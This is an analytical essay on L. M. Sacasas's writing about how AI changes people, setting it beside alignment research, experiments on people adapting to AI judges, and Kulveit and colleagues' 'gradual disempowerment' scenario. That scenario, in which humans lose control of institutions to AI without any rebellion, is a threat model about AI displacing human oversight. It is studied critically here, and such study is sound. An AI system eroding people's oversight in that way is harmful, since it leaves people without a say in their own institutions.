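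In Quartz's *Instead of asking, “are robots becoming more human?” we need to ask “are humans becoming more robotic?”*, Frischmann argues that people whose surroundings kept them perfectly rational would be behaving like machines, because emotions sometimes make people behave irrationally.

What counts as machine-like changes as machines improve, which makes the label difficult to apply. Suppose a widow phones to close her late husband's account, and the clerk lacks the common sense to depart from the script and insists on speaking to the account holder. In 2011 one could have said the clerk was acting like a computer, but in 2026 a language model would quite possibly handle the call more sensibly. "Machine-like" has become a misleading name for following a script this rigidly.

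A better measure comes from Frischmann's experience with Facebook, which he recounts with Selinger in *Reversing Turing*. Annoyed by a flood of birthday greetings, he changed his listed birthday to a random date. When that date came, the greetings flooded in again. Most of these friends did not know his real birthday and were responding automatically to a prompt. Their greetings show how far the prompt was steering them, whether or not a machine could have sent them. This doesn't make his friends thoughtless people, since they had no particular reason to doubt the date.

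A similar test would work in an office. Researchers could send the same unusual case to twenty clerks, count how many departed from the script, and then see which offices automated first. If the most scripted offices did, after allowing for pay and the cost of the software, that would support Sacasas. The result could also go against him, which the circular version rules out.

### What to do when the machine does it better

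At the end of *Render Unto the Machine*, Sacasas retells the gospel story in which Jesus says to give Caesar the coin that bears Caesar's image. Sacasas says people should likewise let the machine have whatever is stamped with its spirit and keep everything else. This is good advice for someone who writes pointless reports, but not much help to a mathematician, now that a machine can do the part of the job that nobody would have called mechanical.

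But in the essay Sacasas also asks which activities are worth doing for oneself even when a machine would do them better, a question that remains however much AI improves. He discusses it in *Michael Sacasas*, an interview on the podcast The Examined Life, using an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. Before central heating, a family had to cut wood, carry it in and tend the fire. A thermostat provides the warmth with less work and risk, but the family loses a shared task. Similarly, a dishwasher gets the plates clean, but some couples find that they have their best conversations when one washes and the other dries. Sacasas thinks the answer varies from one household to another, and he acknowledges that some of this work has been unfairly divided between men and women.

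In June 2026 he applied the same idea to people who feel that AI has made their abilities pointless. The Convivial Society's *Do Not Resign From Life* starts from his working thesis that AI, as companies currently deploy it, tends to demoralise people. He calls his evidence anecdotal. Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, had begun to hear professors frequently express sadness about AI. Marc Watkins, who also writes about universities, observed that even students who don't use AI can start to doubt whether their skills matter.

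Sacasas replies that if there is something you are meant to do, it doesn't matter that a machine does it as well or better: "It is still your thing to do." Aircraft fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, but that gives the kite no reason to stop flying, because it never flew to be unique. For the sake of argument, he grants that language models can think and reason. His case therefore no longer depends on the machine's work being mechanical, and the proofs of 2026 do not weaken it.

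The kite comparison, however, leaves out the need to earn a living. Sacasas says that people can turn the machine against other people but sets this aside as "a different problem", and concedes in a footnote that many are under pressure to hand their work over. For someone starting out in physics, the two problems are hard to separate. Chandra and colleagues think that supervisors should now give beginners problems like theirs only as practice, not as original research. A student can still enjoy the calculation, but it won't produce the first publication that might have led to a job.

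Moshkovitz was in a more secure position, and her response was close to what Sacasas recommends. After a machine proved the conjecture she had worked on for about seventeen years, she spent weeks learning how the proof worked, with help from GPT-6 Astra. In November she explained it for three hours to nearly 200 people, in person and online.

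## How using AI changes people, and what this means for alignment

In AI research, alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. Sacasas touches on the idea in a single sentence of *Render Unto the Machine*. He writes that AI continues an older pattern of outsourcing, which serves a system "unaligned" with human values, and notes that the word has become fashionable. In his view, the system was already unaligned before AI arrived, because it made people conform to inhuman standards of scale, speed, efficiency and profitability.

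Sacasas does not say so himself, but it follows fairly directly from his argument that an AI could do exactly what its operators want and still fail the people it deals with. Suppose a credit card company replaces its phone staff with an AI agent and tells it to keep every call under six minutes. The agent obeys, tells no lies and never exceeds its permissions. A caller with an unusual problem still doesn't get it solved, because that would take half an hour and the company doesn't want the agent to spend that long on her.

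Alignment researchers know about this gap. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 papers and listed six things an AI could be aligned with, including a user's instructions, preferences, interests and values. They also ask whose values should count. They caution that the preferences people reveal through their behaviour are an unreliable guide to what they want, because people adapt their preferences to their situation. This fits Sacasas's argument well. For example, a caller who has sat through enough phone menus may rate a quick brush-off as good service, and an AI trained on her ratings would learn from preferences those menus had shaped.

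*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which personal assistants follow their users' past preferences while society's norms are changing. The two main risks it identifies are that people's values get locked in and that the variety of norms across a population collapses. Because the simulated people follow rules set by the modellers, the simulations show how an obedient assistant might hold someone back, but not how often that would happen.

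Ordinary alignment work is still useful. An agent that ignored the company's instructions might not help the caller either, and short calls at least shorten queues.

### AI risk and publicity

Sacasas said more about AI risk in Plough's podcast *L. M. Sacasas on Why We Are Not AIs* (2023), recorded in March 2023. He mentioned a survey he knew from the journalist Ezra Klein, in which the median respondent put the chance of some grave risk from AI at about 10%. He found that alarmingly high and asked, as Klein had, why people who believed it didn't stop building AI.

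He suspected that publicity was part of the answer, since a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. He cited GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full for fear of misuse. Sacasas remembered the company releasing it a few weeks later and called this "a kind of publicity stunt", then wondered whether that was too crass. But OpenAI released the model in stages over most of 2019, which fits his suspicion less well. He also granted that some developers sincerely believed in the danger and felt responsible for guiding a new intelligence into the world.

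A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't settle whether the danger is real, and Sacasas did not claim otherwise. He said it was hard for anyone outside the industry to know what was possible, and he spent more of the conversation on "non-apocalyptic" dangers, such as lonely people turning to chatbots for companionship.

In the podcast, Sacasas discussed Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. When a journalist couldn't reproduce his conversations with the model, Lemoine coached her in how to address it. Sacasas saw this as a historic pattern, in which people learn to speak in a way that is "legible to the machine". One of the hosts asked why that was any worse than learning to write good Google searches. Sacasas replied that people using a search engine know what they are doing, whereas people talking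 to a chatbot can slip into believing that it understands them. He thought this deserved attention but was not sure it was a crisis.

### Why Sacasas says AI is not a tool

By June 2026 Sacasas had become more insistent. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, an essay he describes as mildly intemperate, he attacks the idea that AI is "just a tool" and that all will be well if people use it wisely. He relies on a distinction from Illich's later work between tools, which people can put down, and systems, which they live inside. Sacasas says AI is a system, an environment that "works on us from the inside out" while careful users believe they remain unchanged, and he calls their care "beside the point".

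One of his reasons comes from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that a medium changes people's habits of perception whatever its content. If so, checking every answer for mistakes does not protect a user from that change. Steven Johnson had recommended using AI as a researcher, tutor and editor, and asking it for counterarguments. Sacasas cites Charley Johnson's reply that someone can reject every suggestion and still end up somewhere they would not have reached alone. A counterargument from the model is also a confident, outside way of framing the question, and people can surrender their judgement to it just as easily.

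His other reason is that people can't stay vigilant indefinitely. Pascal thought the Stoics were wrong to think that a person can always do what they can do once. Someone may examine the first AI answer of the morning closely and accept the fortieth without checking it.

The evidence in the essay is thin. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told Sacasas that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one, an account Sacasas calls anecdotal. A computer scientist told him that he could feel his judgement shifting. Sacasas also points to nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media, which he says have deformed even the most virtuous users, but he does not compare these users with people who did not use them.

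The line between tool and system is also less clear than the title suggests. A reader commenting in The Convivial Society pointed out that a small AI program that does one job on one computer can be a very useful tool. Another planned to keep calling AI a tool because the word undercuts the idea that AI is a friend. A better test of whether an AI is a tool or a system may be how easily someone can stop using it. An employee cannot stop using a language model that their company has built into email, hiring and performance reviews, but a chemist who asks the same model to reformat a table once a month can easily stop.

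As a remedy, Sacasas proposes training people's perception "in an ascetical mode" rather than teaching them facts about media. Illich had wanted a disciplined recovery of the senses so that people could again trust what they saw and touched, and he thought friendship depended on it. Sacasas invites readers to take up this unfinished project but doesn't prescribe exercises.

### Actions that nobody thinks about

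His other essay that month, *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, is about what happens when AI acts for people. It starts with the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's 1911 remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking. Sacasas notes that Whitehead was discussing mathematical notation, which people learn and then use with their own minds. Athletes similarly repeat a drill until it becomes automatic, which frees them to play creatively, but an athlete who had a machine do the drills would never gain that freedom.

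Sacasas worries that people who hand tasks to AI agents are creating a layer of activity "functionally sundered from active human judgment and oversight". For example, a tenant's agent might negotiate with a landlord's agent and settle on terms that neither person has read. In 1958 Arendt feared that people would become able to do things they could no longer think or speak about, and would need machines to think and speak for them. She saw this as a political problem because people who cannot discuss what they are doing no longer govern themselves.

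Sacasas concedes that opaque systems have existed since at least the start of the industrial age, but he thinks AI differs because it is part of ordinary life and because people set it going themselves. The comparison with the unconscious is loose, as he half admits by calling the essay odd. Unlike the unconscious, an AI agent can keep a log that somebody could read. But the worry doesn't depend on the comparison, since a log protects nobody if no one has the time or skill to read it.

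### Experiments on people adapting to AI

Experiments give firmer evidence than Sacasas's anecdotes. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people emphasised their analytical side and played down emotion and intuition when they thought an AI was judging them.

In one of the studies, 1,138 people described how they approach tasks, then did so again at least four days later. In the first round, some expected an AI to assess them, some expected a person to, and others expected no assessment. Their average analytical scores, on a seven-point scale, were 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. People therefore described themselves as more analytical for a human assessor too, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI. If an employer had selected everyone who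 scored above 6, 27% of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes to describe themselves, knowing that the result would decide whether they joined a research pool. They ranked the analytical attributes higher for an algorithm than for a person, though the difference was small.

Participants were adapting to the machine, though the machine didn't require it. They were guessing what an AI would reward, and they may have guessed wrong. When they first wrote down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be mistaken, they described themselves much as they would have to a human.

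Changes in speech are subtler. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines science and technology podcasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT. It compares how often speakers used each word with an estimate of how often they would have used it without ChatGPT. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most strongly, 15 showed a credible change. Eleven of the twelve clearest changes were increases, and the exception was "underscore". Some hosts may have been reading scripts that AI helped to write, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how they talk at home. Picking up a word is also a much smaller change than losing one's judgement.

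Results on writing conflict. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people wrote short stories with or without AI help, and the AI-assisted stories were significantly more alike on 19 of 28 tests, even though the writers had put real effort into making them their own. The AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished stories were, on measures that compare whole texts rather than individual words. Editing varied the wording but left more of the structure and style alike, which supports Sacasas's point about careful users. But incentives also mattered, since AI-assisted stories in the second study were more diverse under one reward scheme than under the other on 6 of 7 measures.

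An experiment with students, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found no such convergence. Access to AI also improved the students' essays, by 0.35 standard deviations for use of evidence and 0.27 for style and clarity. By the second session the essays showed no trace of AI-generated text, so the students were probably doing their own writing.

The results for mathematics are more worrying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they retained. It distinguishes "cognitive offloading", such as using a calculator for arithmetic while still working out the problem, from "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. Calculators and search engines had not caused a similar loss of knowledge. But the pattern depended on students'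 age and on supervision, which counts against the view that care makes no difference. Rewards for accuracy seem to be a weaker safeguard. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

Together, these experiments support Sacasas's claim that AI changes its users, and also people who merely expect it to judge them. They don't support his stronger claim that AI changes people regardless of how they use it.

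### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a conclusion close to the one about the obedient phone agent, but for whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
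2. AI that can replace workers, officials and soldiers removes much of that need.
3. Companies and states that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't.
4. Institutions then drift away from what people want, even if every AI system does its own job as specified.

One of their comparisons is with states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits might behave the same way.

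Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to adapt to machines. Culture may come to favour whatever AI can easily understand, and artists may cater to AI as some already do to recommendation algorithms. In the extreme case, laws become so suited to machines that citizens cannot follow them without AI help. Sacasas would see all of this as people becoming legible to machines.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have so far been fairly well aligned with people because they needed people. Sacasas thinks institutions were unaligned even then, because they needed people to behave like machines. His call to the credit card company, in which one employee departed from the script, suggests that each view is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues value this kind of discretion, and note that officials interpret rules and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI took over the whole department, customers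 would lose the one employee who might have departed from the script. On Sacasas's account, they would lose less, because the company had already removed most of its employees' discretion.

The forecast depends on AI continuing to improve and spread. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even if progress continues, governments could respond. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Unlike these collective measures, Sacasas's June 2026 essays mostly recommend personal discipline, which may help people keep their own judgement but won't stop their employers from losing business to fully automated rivals.

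### Adapting people to AI on purpose

Some alignment researchers want people to adapt to AI. Shen and colleagues propose "bidirectional" alignment, which combines aligning AI to humans with aligning humans to AI. By the second half they mean helping people to understand, criticise, collaborate with and adapt to AI, though it sounds alarmingly like "Man Conforms", the slogan of the Chicago fair. A doctor who learns which scans a diagnostic program tends to misread, and trusts it less on those, has aligned herself to AI in this sense. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, likewise want people to engage critically with AI and evolve alongside it.

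Sacasas would have little reason to object to the doctor, but he might doubt that her training was enough, since he thinks AI alters perception as well as beliefs. Shen and colleagues partly share that concern. They criticise alignment research for treating human values as fixed, even though using AI may change them.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) extends the idea with a method in which both partners in a task adapt to each other, within a "budget" that limits how far their behaviour can shift. The method improved joint performance by 46% and robustness in unfamiliar situations by 23%. But the human partners were simulated by software, which has no skills or independence to lose. The paper acknowledges that the method needs testing with real people, and that a technical limit does not settle how far AI should be allowed to shape human behaviour.

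Whether an adaptation is desirable depends largely on who benefits from it. The doctor's patients benefit from what she learns. A job applicant who hides her intuition from an algorithm may benefit nobody, since even the employer gets a less accurate picture of her.

### If careful users change anyway, why train?

A long-time reader of The Convivial Society found a tension in the essay on tools. The reader asked what training can do if AI deforms even diligent users, since asceticism makes sense only if it changes the outcome. And if asceticism means learning what to refuse and when, it looks a lot like learning to use AI wisely, which the essay seems to dismiss.

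The objection is a good one against the essay's strongest sentences. But Sacasas also allows that people differ in how well they resist surrendering their judgement. If resistance comes in degrees, training could increase it. In that case care still matters, and his claim is the more modest one that care is less reliable than people think.

Another reader, a former student of Borgmann, suggested a way around the problem in a comment on the essay about the unconscious. Borgmann used to quote Churchill's remark that people shape their buildings and the buildings then shape them. Since nobody can be vigilant all day, people should use the moments when they are reflective to arrange their surroundings in ways that lead to good habits. A family that keeps phones out of the kitchen, for instance, doesn't have to resist them at every meal. This answers Pascal's point about the Stoics, but it works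 only for people who control their surroundings, and the commenter thinks technology companies are taking that control away.

The hiring experiments also offer some encouragement, because a short writing exercise was enough to stop people from reshaping themselves for an algorithm, at least for the next task. The experiment wasn't designed to answer the much harder question of whether anything similar works against years of daily use.

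### Who is responsible

The other objection comes from Leo Marx, whom Sacasas quotes at length in a footnote. Marx wrote, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." He thought that people who treat technology as a force in its own right avoid hard decisions and come to feel politically powerless. Sacasas's claim that AI works on people from the inside out is open to this criticism, because it leaves out the companies that build AI and the managers who buy it.

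Sacasas replies in the same footnote that he agrees the word "technology" impedes clear thinking and obscures responsibility, but disagrees with some of what Marx says about the agency of material things. He doesn't spell out the disagreement there. The two positions are compatible up to a point. For example, a speed bump slows drivers whatever they think of it, but a council chose to install it and can remove it.

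Marx's warning applies more strongly to *Render Unto the Machine*, where Sacasas mainly blames "the system". That is fair to the phone staff, who did not write their scripts, but it is rather easy on the people who did. In the invented credit card company, a manager chose the six-minute limit and could raise it whether a person or an AI was answering the phone.
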